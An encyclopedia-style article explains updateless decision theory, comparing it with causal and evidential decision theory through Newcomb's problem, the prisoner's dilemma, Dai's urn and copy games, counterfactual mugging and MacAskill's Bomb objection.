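# Updateless decision theory and cooperation with agents that cannot be observed

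## Background: standard decision theories and the prisoner's dilemma

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed in 2009 on the internet forum LessWrong. An agent that follows UDT works out which plan looked best before any evidence came in, then does what that plan prescribes for its actual situation. Supporters of the theory argue that such an agent should sometimes make a sacrifice to benefit a stranger whose choice it cannot see, whose way of deciding it cannot check, or whom it could never meet or signal, because the stranger may be reasoning in a similar way. More orthodox theories of rational choice mostly imply that it should not. The dispute grows out of standard ideas in decision theory and game theory, and out of two puzzles, Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

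### Expected utility, updating and policies

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under all the theories below, the agent maximizes expected utility. The theories differ in which probabilities they use and in whether the agent compares single acts or whole plans.

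Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is a mild nuisance, so it has a utility of 6 whatever the weather. Going without has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Before looking outside, she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. These probabilities, which she holds before making any observation, are her prior. Under this prior, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 6 and leaving it has an expected utility of 5.

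Now she looks out of the window. Suppose the morning sky is dark on 80 percent of wet days and on 20 percent of dry ones. If she sees a dark sky, she updates by discarding the possibilities in which the sky is clear and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. The probability of rain rises to 0.8, so leaving the umbrella is worth only 2. If she sees a clear sky, the probability of rain falls to 0.2, so leaving it is worth 8.

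She could also have done all of this thinking the night before, by choosing a policy. A policy is a complete mapping from every possible observation to an action. With two observations and two actions there are four of them, and the prior alone is enough to rank them:

| Policy | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 6 |
| Never take it | 5 |
| Take it only if the sky is dark | 7 |
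| Take it only if the sky is clear | 4 |

The best policy prescribes the same acts that she would choose by looking first and updating. The two methods agree in ordinary problems, so it does not matter which one an agent uses. They can prescribe different acts when the outcome after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after a different one. Unlike the weather, another agent who is trying to predict her might create this dependence.

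McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, treats policies as mappings from inputs to outputs, which is the natural description if the agent is a computer program. The number of policies grows quickly. With ten possible observations and two actions, there are already 1,024.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* starts with a student who decides not to study for an exam because he thinks the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to treat the result as fixed, when studying makes passing more likely. The average for studying must weight the outcomes by the probabilities of passing and failing *if he studies*. Philosophers have interpreted that "if" in two ways.

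The probability that a student passes if he studies can be read as a conditional probability, which is the probability he gives to both studying and passing, divided by the probability he gives to studying. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses this reading. Under EDT, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on choosing that act. The value of an act A is the sum of P(S | A) × U(S and A) over all possible states of the world S.

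Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing P(S | A) with the probability that S would hold if the agent did A. The two probabilities are often but not always equal. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but the first toss does not influence the second. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed Stalnaker's idea in print in 1978 and distinguished the causal theory from the evidential one.

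In Newcomb's problem, a large sum of money depends on that small gap. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A highly reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted the agent would take that box alone.

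| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT treats her own choice as evidence about the forecast. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, as in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and utility equals dollars, her expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box (0.99 × $1,000,000) and $11,000 for taking both (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000). She therefore takes one box, and would do so at any predictor accuracy above 50.05 percent.

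A follower of CDT reasons that the money is already in place, so her choice cannot change the probability q that the opaque box is full. Taking that box alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both. This is also a dominance argument, meaning that one option does better than the other in every possible state of the world.

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39 percent of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31 percent towards taking one. The gap was wider among the survey's 48 decision theorists, of whom 73 percent favoured two boxes and 21 percent one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on LessWrong. Defenders of UDT, who want the agent to take one box, therefore hold a minority position among the people who study the problem most, though a headcount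 is weak evidence about who is right.

The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem is rigged to reward irrationality. They can also concede, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, that a rational person who expects to face the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will cause a favourable forecast. They still hold that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. One of the main points of dispute is whether a theory of rationality can recommend a disposition but reject the act it leads to, since UDT has the agent evaluate the policy and then act on it.

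### The prisoner's dilemma

Newcomb's predictor has no stake in the outcome. The prisoner's dilemma puts a second player with interests of her own in the predictor's place. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied games of this type at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Whatever the other does, each is better off confessing, yet both would rather that both stayed silent than that both confessed. In the general game, staying silent becomes "cooperate" and confessing becomes "defect". The payoffs used from here on are these, with the row player's first:

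| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 3 instead of 2. If the other player defects, defecting brings 1 instead of 0. Defection therefore dominates. The other player faces the same payoffs, so two players who follow the dominance argument get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that each player needs to know only their own payoffs to follow this argument, not whether the other is rational or what the other wants. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

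All of this assumes that the players meet only once. If they expected to meet again, each could punish defection or reward cooperation in later rounds, and ordinary self-interest might then support cooperating. The arguments for UDT are meant to work without later rounds.

The table has a second description that makes the link to Newcomb's problem plain. Each player can either take 1 point for herself or cause the other to receive 2. Replace the 1 with $1,000 and the 2 with $1,000,000, and each player is in effect looking at a transparent box that she can take and an opaque box that the other player has or has not filled. Lewis argued in 1979 that when the two players think alike, each of them faces a Newcomb problem. (Not everyone accepts this: Hurley and Bermúdez have argued that the two puzzles differ significantly.)

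CDT recommends defecting for the same reason it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. EDT's recommendation depends on how strongly the player's move is evidence about the other player's. Suppose she believes that, whichever move she makes, the other will make the same one with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p, so EDT recommends cooperating only if p is above 75 percent. This threshold is much higher than the 50.05 percent in Newcomb's problem because the other player's cooperation is worth only twice the sure gain from defecting, while the large prize in Newcomb's problem is a thousand times the sure gain. If her move is no evidence about the other's, EDT recommends defecting, as CDT does.

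The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter offered a reason to expect a stranger's choice to match one's own in his June 1983 column for *Scientific American*, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). Two schoolchildren in different counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. Hofstadter argued that if reason alone determines what to do in a symmetric dilemma, it must lead every rational player to the same choice. Either all cooperate or all defect, and every player prefers that all cooperate. He called players *superrational* if they reason this way and count on one another to do so. He tested the idea by asking twenty friends to each send in one move to play against the other nineteen for real money. Each pairing paid $3 apiece for mutual cooperation, $1 apiece for mutual defection and $5 to a lone defector. Universal cooperation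 would have paid $57 each. Fourteen friends defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each.

The cooperators' reasons do little to support Hofstadter's argument either. One had flipped a coin, another did not want a magazine to record him as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about cooperating. Scott Buresh, one of the defectors, came closer to the intended argument. He took his own wavering as representative of everyone's and estimated that a third of the players would cooperate, but he then treated that number as fixed and defected because that was his best reply to it. A superrational player must believe that the others are similar to her, treat her own final decision as bearing on theirs, and have good grounds for thinking that they do the same.

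### Three kinds of partner that an agent cannot observe

Hofstadter's friends could not see one another's moves and did not know who else was playing. Discussions of cooperation with "unobservable" agents often conflate several conditions that require different arguments.

In the mildest case, the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, only the *choice* is unseen. The players move at the same time or in separate rooms, but each may know a great deal about how the other thinks. Letting one player see the other's move does not remove the problem. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer who receives help first has no selfish reason to return it. Similarly, in the payoffs above, a second player who has just seen the first cooperate gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. The second player has four policies: always cooperate,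 always defect, copy the first move, or do the opposite. The first player would gladly cooperate with someone committed to copying, but she has to move before the second player has done anything to reveal which policy he follows.

The problem is harder when the *program* is hidden, so that neither player can read or verify the other's decision procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peter Danielson's work on players who are transparent to each other, which he designed as computer programs that can read and run their opponents' code. A naive pair of such programs may loop forever, each waiting for the other's move, but Danielson built programs that cooperate with copies of themselves and still defect against unconditional defectors. Programs can't use this method if they can't read each other's code. A commenter on Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described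 a case in which two people each write an AI, and the AIs play one prisoner's dilemma without access to each other's source code. The commenter suspected that the programmers would want their AIs to defect.

In the most extreme case, the partners can have no causal contact. The two prisoners are isolated from each other, but the prosecutor collects both answers, and each answer changes the other prisoner's sentence. Agents without causal contact cannot affect each other even in this indirect way. To cooperate, each would have to do something in its own surroundings that the other would want done there, without ever learning whether the other has done its part. Writers on the subject call this acausal trade. Dai's founding post contains a starting point for the idea but does not describe a bargain. In one example, Dai supposes that every mathematical structure exists and gives an agent preferences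 about all of them, so that it can care about places it will never reach.

An agent can know another agent's program without seeing its choice, as with two copies of one program in separate rooms. The reverse is also possible, since Hume's farmers can watch each other work without knowing each other's policy. An argument that justifies cooperating with a distant copy may therefore not justify cooperating with a stranger across the table whose program is unknown.

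### Where updateless decision theory came from

In March 2006 Dai sent a mailing list a message that he later called "a 2006 proto-UDT", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. The theory took shape on LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had started in February 2009. That March, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presented a case in which a reliable predictor asks you for $100 after you lose a coin toss. If you had won, it would have paid you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would hand over the $100 after losing. Yudkowsky had an unpublished "timeless" decision theory that people on the forum kept trying to reconstruct. Dai saw little hope that it would appear soon, so on August 13 he combined ideas from these discussions with some of his own in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky replied within days with *Ingredients of Timeless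 Decision Theory* (2009), a short list of the ideas behind his theory. The name "updateless" came after Dai's post. In February 2010 Dai published a correction that made the agent choose among whole policies.

Dai framed the matter as a design problem, asking the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and to a string X containing all its memories and sense data, and it must choose an output Y. "Run S" is no answer, because the question is what S should be. This framing suits programmers, who must decide in advance how a machine will respond to every input, but the theory does not depend on it. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by a newcomer to the forum, argued that Dai's post held a simple lesson about decision problems that readers could separate from what it called "AI-noise".

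## How updateless decision theory chooses a policy

Dai published two versions of the theory. Under UDT1, from 2009, the agent picks the best output for the one input it has received. Under UDT1.1, from 2010, the agent picks the best whole policy and then applies it to the input. Dai had assumed that the two versions would always lead to the same behaviour, until he found a simple game in which they did not.

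### The 2009 algorithm

*Towards a New Decision Theory* describes an agent as a program S that receives an input X and must return an output Y. The designer gives S a list of world programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, each of which computes everything that happens in one possible universe. A world program may call S as a subroutine, passing it an input and then continuing with the output S returns. The agent acts in that world each time S is called. The full record of a world program's run is its execution history, and a utility function U assigns a number to every combination of histories E = ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, with one history for each world program.

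A world program represents other people only as code. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* points out that S has to predict them as it would predict any mechanism, rather than by asking what would be rational given their goals. S therefore has no separate rule for partners or rivals. If it cooperates with someone, it must be because of how that person's code is related to S.

When the program S receives X, it considers each possible output Y in turn. It supposes that S returns Y on input X, then works out how the world programs would run. Any world program that calls S with X would get Y back, and S can trace what happens next. A world program might also contain a different subroutine that always gives the same answer as S, or only the first bit of that answer, and the supposition changes what that subroutine returns too.

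S will rarely be able to trace all this with certainty. Dai therefore assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how likely each combination of histories would be. McAllister writes this as a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the world programs would have the histories E if S returned Y on input X. The expected utility of an output is then

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E),

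where the sum runs over all combinations of histories. S returns the output for which this number is highest.

M covers uncertainty about what the programs would do, but the agent may also be unsure which program describes its own universe. Dai's design puts this second uncertainty in the utility function, U. If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, U is a weighted sum, p1u1(E1) + p2u2(E2) + …, whose weights are the agent's prior.

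### Why nothing is updated

The umbrella problem shows what becomes of updating. Its two kinds of weather and two kinds of sky make four world programs:

| World program | Weight | Input to S | Utility if S returns "take" | Utility if S returns "leave" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, dark sky | 0.4 | dark | 6 | 0 |
| Dry, dark sky | 0.1 | dark | 6 | 10 |
| Rain, clear sky | 0.1 | clear | 6 | 0 |
| Dry, clear sky | 0.4 | clear | 6 | 10 |

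Suppose that S receives the input "dark". In the two dark-sky worlds, returning "take" contributes 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 3 to the total, and returning "leave" contributes 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. S also counts the clear-sky worlds. If S would leave the umbrella under a clear sky, those worlds add 4 to both totals, making them 7 and 5, so S takes the umbrella.

An agent who updated would compare 6 with 2 instead of 7 with 5, and she would also take the umbrella. Dai notes that S can skip any world that never calls it with X and does not otherwise depend on its answer, since that world cannot affect the comparison. This saves work, but it isn't updating, because S never sets a probability to zero or rescales the rest. The shortcut is safe only if what S would do under a dark sky doesn't affect the clear-sky worlds. In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the world in which you win the toss depends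 on what you would do after losing, and the two methods give different answers.

Dai's demonstration uses an urn of 5 red balls and 5 white ones. A world program draws all ten, one at a time, without replacement. Before each draw it passes S the colours drawn so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball will be red. The score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that S gave to the colour that came up, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. The goal is for S to get the highest average score over all 10! (3,628,800) possible orders of the balls.

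Consider what S should return when the history is a single red ball. Half of the orders, 1,814,400, begin with red. In 806,400 of those the second ball is red, and in the other 1,008,000 it is white. If S returns p, its answer contributes

806,400 × log p + 1,008,000 × log(1 − p)

to the total, and this is highest when p = 806,400 / 1,814,400 = 4/9. A Bayesian who had seen one red ball would say 4/9 as well, since four of the nine balls left are red. S never had to discard the orders that begin with white. They simply never ask S for its answer to the history "red", so they add the same amount whatever p is.

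The same reasoning applies to every other history. In the sample run that Dai printed, S returns 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4 as the balls are drawn, and then 0 three times because no red balls are left. The run scores about −7.98. A perfect predictor gets this score in every run, because the 252 possible colour sequences are equally likely and log₂ 252 is about 7.98. A program that ignored the history and always returned 1/2 would score −10.

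### The fault in UDT1

In the urn example, the total score is a sum with a separate term for each history. The best answer to one history doesn't depend on the answers to the others, so S can find the best policy by choosing each output separately. Dai's counterexample is a game in which the payoff depends on two answers jointly.

Omega, the powerful and truthful being who sets many of these puzzles, tells you that it has just copied you. The copies are numbered 1 and 2, and you are number 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

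When S, a program that runs UDT1, receives input 1, it has to estimate what would happen if it returned A. That depends on what S returns on input 2, so its mathematical intuition must include an assumption about how the two outputs are related. One natural assumption is that they always match, because the same program produces both. Returning A and returning B then both lead to $0, so S breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the first option in alphabetical order. The other copy does the same, so both return A and get nothing.

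Suppose instead that the mathematical intuition predicts that the two answers always differ. Then A and B both lead to $10, so S is again indifferent and chooses A by the same tie-break, as does the other copy. They still get nothing, and this time the prediction behind the choice was false. Tossing coins would have earned each copy $5 on average.

UDT1 can succeed here if its designer gives it a mathematical intuition that assigns probability 1 to copy 2 choosing B when the input is 1, and to copy 1 choosing A when the input is 2. Copy 1 then chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, each gets $10, and both predictions are correct. But the opposite predictions work equally well, with copy 1 choosing B and copy 2 choosing A, and the rules of the game don't favour either outcome. A designer who builds in the first set of predictions has therefore solved the problem for S. The formula for UDT1 is compatible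 with success in this game, but it does not explain how an agent would reach the solution.

### Choosing the whole policy

UDT1.1 puts the input aside at the start. In McAllister's notation, M now takes a policy f in place of a single input and output, so M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would have the histories E if S implemented f. S calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

for every policy f that it might be implementing, and picks the policy f* with the highest value. Only then does it consult the input X, and it returns f*(X). If it remembers f*, it never needs to calculate another expected utility.

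In the game with the numbered copies there are four policies:

| Policy | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | A | A | $0 |
| f2 | B | B | $0 |
| f3 | A | B | $10 |
| f4 | B | A | $10 |

The policies f3 and f4 tie for first place, so S still needs a tie-break. Both copies rank the same four policies with the same program, and neither has used its number yet, so any tie-break they share leads them to the same policy. If that policy is f3, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. Breaking ties the same way made UDT1 fail, but it does no harm here because the copies apply the tie-break to policies instead of outputs.

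UDT1 can also go wrong when there is no tie. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes an experimenter who tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose the agent sees heads and believes that, whatever it says now, there is a probability q that it would ask for $10 after tails. Asking for $10 is then worth 10q and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so a UDT1 agent asks for $10 if q is above two thirds. If it is equally pessimistic after tails, it asks for $10 there too, which makes its pessimism accurate. A UDT1.1 agent instead compares all four policies. Always asking for $10 is worth $10, always asking for $20 is worth $20, and the two policies that give different answers for heads and tails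 are worth nothing, so it asks for $20 whichever way the coin lands.

The idea of choosing among whole policies predates UDT. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994, and mention a procedure like Dai's that Meacham proposed in 2010. They treat choosing among policies as one of two separable ideas in UDT. The other is that an agent should count the effects of its decision wherever the same reasoning occurs. They describe a version of CDT that adopts the first idea without the second.

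Dai's repair is limited to games in which every agent has the same program and the same preferences. Two agents with different programs might break the tie between f3 and f4 differently, especially if Omega had labelled the agents with, say, playing-card suits, which have no standard order. Dai also doubted that considering the connections between decisions could lead agents with different preferences to a fair result, since his example showed that it could not guarantee a good result even for copies who wanted the same thing.

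### Does UDT1.1 select among equilibria?

The 2018 post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* considers players who have different programs but share a goal. It argues that in any game where all players have the same utility function, "everyone uses UDT" is a Nash equilibrium and gives them all the highest expected utility available. No one then has a motive to cheat you, so you could follow UDT without proving anything about how the other players' minds work, provided that they are rational enough. A reader objected that this fails if the others have settled on some other plan. The post's author agreed that you are justified in *assuming* that the others use UDT, which is a weaker claim than saying you don't need the assumption. The argument still gives a reason to cooperate with partners whose programs you can't read. As the post acknowledges, it doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because the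 players there value the same outcome differently.

One commenter on the post thought that the step from UDT1 to UDT1.1 lets agents select the best equilibrium when a game has several. The post's author thought that it lets them reach equilibria that UDT1 could not, and offered two games to distinguish these views. In both games, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

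In the first game, Alice and Bob each win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Although the game has a good equilibrium and a worse one, the author held that UDT1 can solve it. If Alice and Bob run the same program, S, on the same input, they must press the same button, so S compares $100 with $200 and presses button 2.

In the second game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may or may not match. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys and nothing if neither does. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, but the author held that UDT1 cannot find it. This conclusion comes from a strict reading of the theory, in which S acts only on facts it can prove. UDT1 then tries to prove theorems such as "if everyone who is told to press button 1 does so, the payoff is $500".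 Alice cannot prove this, because Bob may have been told to press button 2, and the theorem's condition does not specify what he would do in that case. UDT1.1 can prove that the policy "press the button you are told to press" pays $500.

The commenter replied that UDT1 would obey anyway, unless it believed that its own obedience made the other player's less likely. The payoffs support a stronger reply, because Alice gets at least $100 if she obeys and at most $100 if she disobeys, whatever Bob does and however his choice is connected with hers. A version of UDT1 that reasons with probabilities will therefore never strictly prefer to disobey. The second game is a problem only for a version that must prove an exact payoff. A variant of Dai's game from the same discussion supports the author's case better. Suppose the copies get $20 each if copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, but only $10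 each for the reverse. This removes the tie, and no output is safe regardless of what the other copy does, so UDT1 cannot find the right pairing unless its mathematical intuition happens to favour it.

The first game also has a weakness, because the author's solution requires Alice and Bob to have the same input. If they do, a policy is just a choice of button, and UDT1 and UDT1.1 are the same rule. But Dai's X contains everything the agent remembers and perceives, and two people in different rooms will never have exactly the same memories and perceptions. When the inputs differ, a UDT1 agent needs some further reason to believe that the two outputs are linked, as the commenter suspected.

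A theorem in Jessica Taylor's post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* supports the commenter's view. It covers agents who respond only to their current observation and whose boundary with the world is clear. Taylor proves that under the best overall policy, each act is also the best one by CDT's standards, if the agent holds the rest of the policy fixed and weights the situations it might be in by how often the policy would lead to them (the self-indication assumption, or SIA). But a policy can pass this test at every observation and still be a poor one, as "always ask for $10" is in the wiki's example, so in this setting UDT1.1 does select among equilibria. If S reasons only by proof, UDT1 may have no grounds for any choice, and then the author's description fits better. The author conceded that the distinction might become less clear once S has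 a mathematical intuition, and that nobody could tell until someone had specified how that intuition works.

### What the theory leaves open

Nobody has fully specified M. S is a fixed program, so it has only one output for any given input. When M assigns probabilities to what would follow from a different output, it assumes something mathematically impossible. This is known as the problem of logical counterfactuals. McAllister's version requires only that the probabilities are not negative and add up to one, and he notes that Dai does not even settle how much of the world programs' code M can read. Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2014 that no fully satisfactory treatment existed, and the wiki entry still says that logical uncertainty lacks a proper formalization.

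This gap affects every claim about what UDT recommends. In the game with the numbered copies, UDT1.1 hardly needs M, because the world program contains only copies of S and the policy determines the whole run. If a stranger's code replaces the second copy, M has to estimate how the stranger's output would vary with S's policy, and different estimates lead to different choices. Anyone who claims that UDT would cooperate with the stranger is assuming a particular estimate and needs to justify it.

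Dai also gives no rule for setting the prior. For an agent that updates, early guesses about which world is actual usually matter less as evidence comes in. Under UDT, the weights on the world programs never change. Keeping them fixed makes no difference in the umbrella problem or the urn, but where one world's payoff depends on what the agent would do in another, the original weights determine the choice, whatever the agent later observes. Dai himself named two further gaps. Someone would have to translate human preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs, and maximizing expected utility was only a placeholder until there was a better account of mathematical uncertainty.

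Finally, checking every policy can take too much computation. An agent that sees one of two signals before each of three actions, and remembers every signal, can face 14 histories. If it has two options for each action, that makes 2¹⁴, or 16,384, policies. With five actions there are 62 histories and more than four quintillion policies. Ordinary problems don't require checking them one by one. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) cites an older result that if a single agent never forgets anything, a computer can find its best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the decision tree.

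The problems that motivate UDT involve two copies of one program, or an agent and a predictor's simulation of it. Each pair acts like a single agent with gaps in its memory, since neither member knows what the other has seen. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, for such agents, it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given expected utility. No efficient method can therefore handle every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds even for trees three moves deep with three actions at each decision.

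The difficulty also arises in practice. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues built 61 test problems of this type for *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), and a leading commercial solver that guarantees the best policy failed on all but tiny ones. They then used faster methods that look for a policy the agent could not improve by deviating from it just once. These methods scale much better, but such a policy can still be far from the best, a weakness UDT1.1 was meant to fix.

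## Why the agent does not update before choosing

Nesov's counterfactual mugging is the standard case in which an agent that follows UDT acts differently from one that updates. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. *Counterfactual Mugging* rules out simpler reasons for paying by specifying that you first hear of the game after the coin has landed tails, that you will never meet Omega again, and that paying has no further effects.

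Under UDT, heads and tails are two world programs with a weight of 0.5 each:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A UDT agent therefore pays. An agent who updates on tails discards the heads column and compares −$100 with $0, so followers of CDT and EDT refuse. The UDT agent also knows that the coin landed tails, but it uses that knowledge only to look up what its policy prescribes, not to choose the policy. Paying is the better policy even if the coin is biased, as long as the prior probability of heads is above about 1 percent.

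### Consistency over time

The main argument for paying is that an agent who refuses goes against her own earlier preference. The LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if she would sometimes strictly prefer to commit in advance to a different choice from the one she later makes. A follower of EDT is inconsistent in this way because she would agree before the toss to pay on tails, but refuses after seeing tails.

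For a follower of CDT, the timing of Omega's prediction matters more than the timing of the toss. Suppose Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running a copy. Before the scan, she would commit to paying, because the commitment would cause the copy to pay too. After the scan, she would refuse to commit, even if the coin had not yet landed, because she could no longer change the copy.

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* who worked on AI argued that any agent able to rewrite itself would turn itself into one that pays, so a theory that recommends refusing is unstable. This is only partly true of a CDT agent. It has reason to rewrite itself for the sake of future scans, but it gains nothing by changing today if Omega scanned it yesterday, so it would not turn itself into a full UDT agent.

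The same conflict arises in ordinary game theory. Suppose Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. If Bob believes her, he doesn't steal. But once he has stolen, revenge only leaves her worse off, so the threat is irrational under standard game theory, which requires every step of a plan to still be worth taking when the time comes to take it. This requirement is called subgame perfection. UDT drops it, so Alice should carry out the threat if people rarely steal from those who retaliate.

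Suppose the first of Hume's two farmers can tell whether the second will return his help, and helps only if so. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a policy of returning help is worth 2 to the second farmer, and a policy of never helping is worth 1. Once he has been helped, he gets 2 by returning the help and 3 by not returning it. An updateless farmer still returns it, because he follows the policy that was best before the help arrived. Refusing to update can thus support cooperation when an agent has already learned its partner's move or which role it has to play. In a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, the players have learned nothing of this kind, so the case for cooperating has to depend on a link between their decisions.

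### Keeping a secret

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game with the same structure that needs no Omega. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob, who is in the next room and cannot see her face. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes.

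If Alice sees a low card and shows it, Bob's p falls to 0 and she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he concludes that any card she hides is high, and she loses $1 whenever she draws a high one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows a card, p stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. When Alice hides a low card, she loses 25 cents she could have kept, but the same policy would have saved her 75 cents if the card had been high.

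The game makes the puzzle less outlandish, since Bob only needs to be good at reasoning about Alice. Her reason to hide low cards depends on that skill. If Bob couldn't tell what sort of player she was and said one half about every hidden card, showing low cards would cut her average loss to 12.5 cents. An updateless agent gives something up in one situation to improve how others treat it in another, and this works only if the others' beliefs depend on its actual policy.

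### Accepting a loss with open eyes

The obvious objection is that a person who pays Omega $100 knows she will get nothing for it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill turned this objection into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. MacAskill was criticizing functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 theory, in which an agent chooses the best output for the mathematical function that its decision implements. The same objection applies to UDT.

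In MacAskill's example, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated you to see which box you would choose. She would put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone else. Under CDT and EDT, you pay the $100 and live. According to MacAskill, under FDT you take Left and burn to death.

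A policy of taking Left does no harm unless the predictor errs, while a policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time. Left therefore has the higher expected utility under the prior, unless you think dying is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100.

According to a reply to MacAskill's essay, the best policy depends on what the simulated person sees. If she sees an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The predictor then almost always leaves Left empty, and if it puts a bomb there by mistake, you take Right, pay $100 and survive. In this version, UDT recommends taking Right when you see a bomb, as MacAskill does. The example is an objection to UDT only if the simulated person also sees a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) makes this condition explicit by having Omega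 predict your response to exactly the scene in front of you.

Demski replied to MacAskill that a decision problem should include how agents come to face it, and that a theory should be judged by expected utility over that whole process. In Bomb, people disposed to take Left almost never see a bomb. On this view, someone who does see one is like a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost. But the gambler has already lost the money, whereas the person facing the bomb can still pay $100 to save her life.

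MacAskill also objected to judging choices by the prior at all. He argued that if you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since found that you prefer hummus, by this standard you should still eat avocado. Demski answered that the best policy, judged by the prior, is to eat whichever one you turn out to like. Demski is right, because a UDT agent responds to evidence when doing so is part of the best plan.

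Schwarz raised a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you, and is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Under FDT you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and refusing can't change that.

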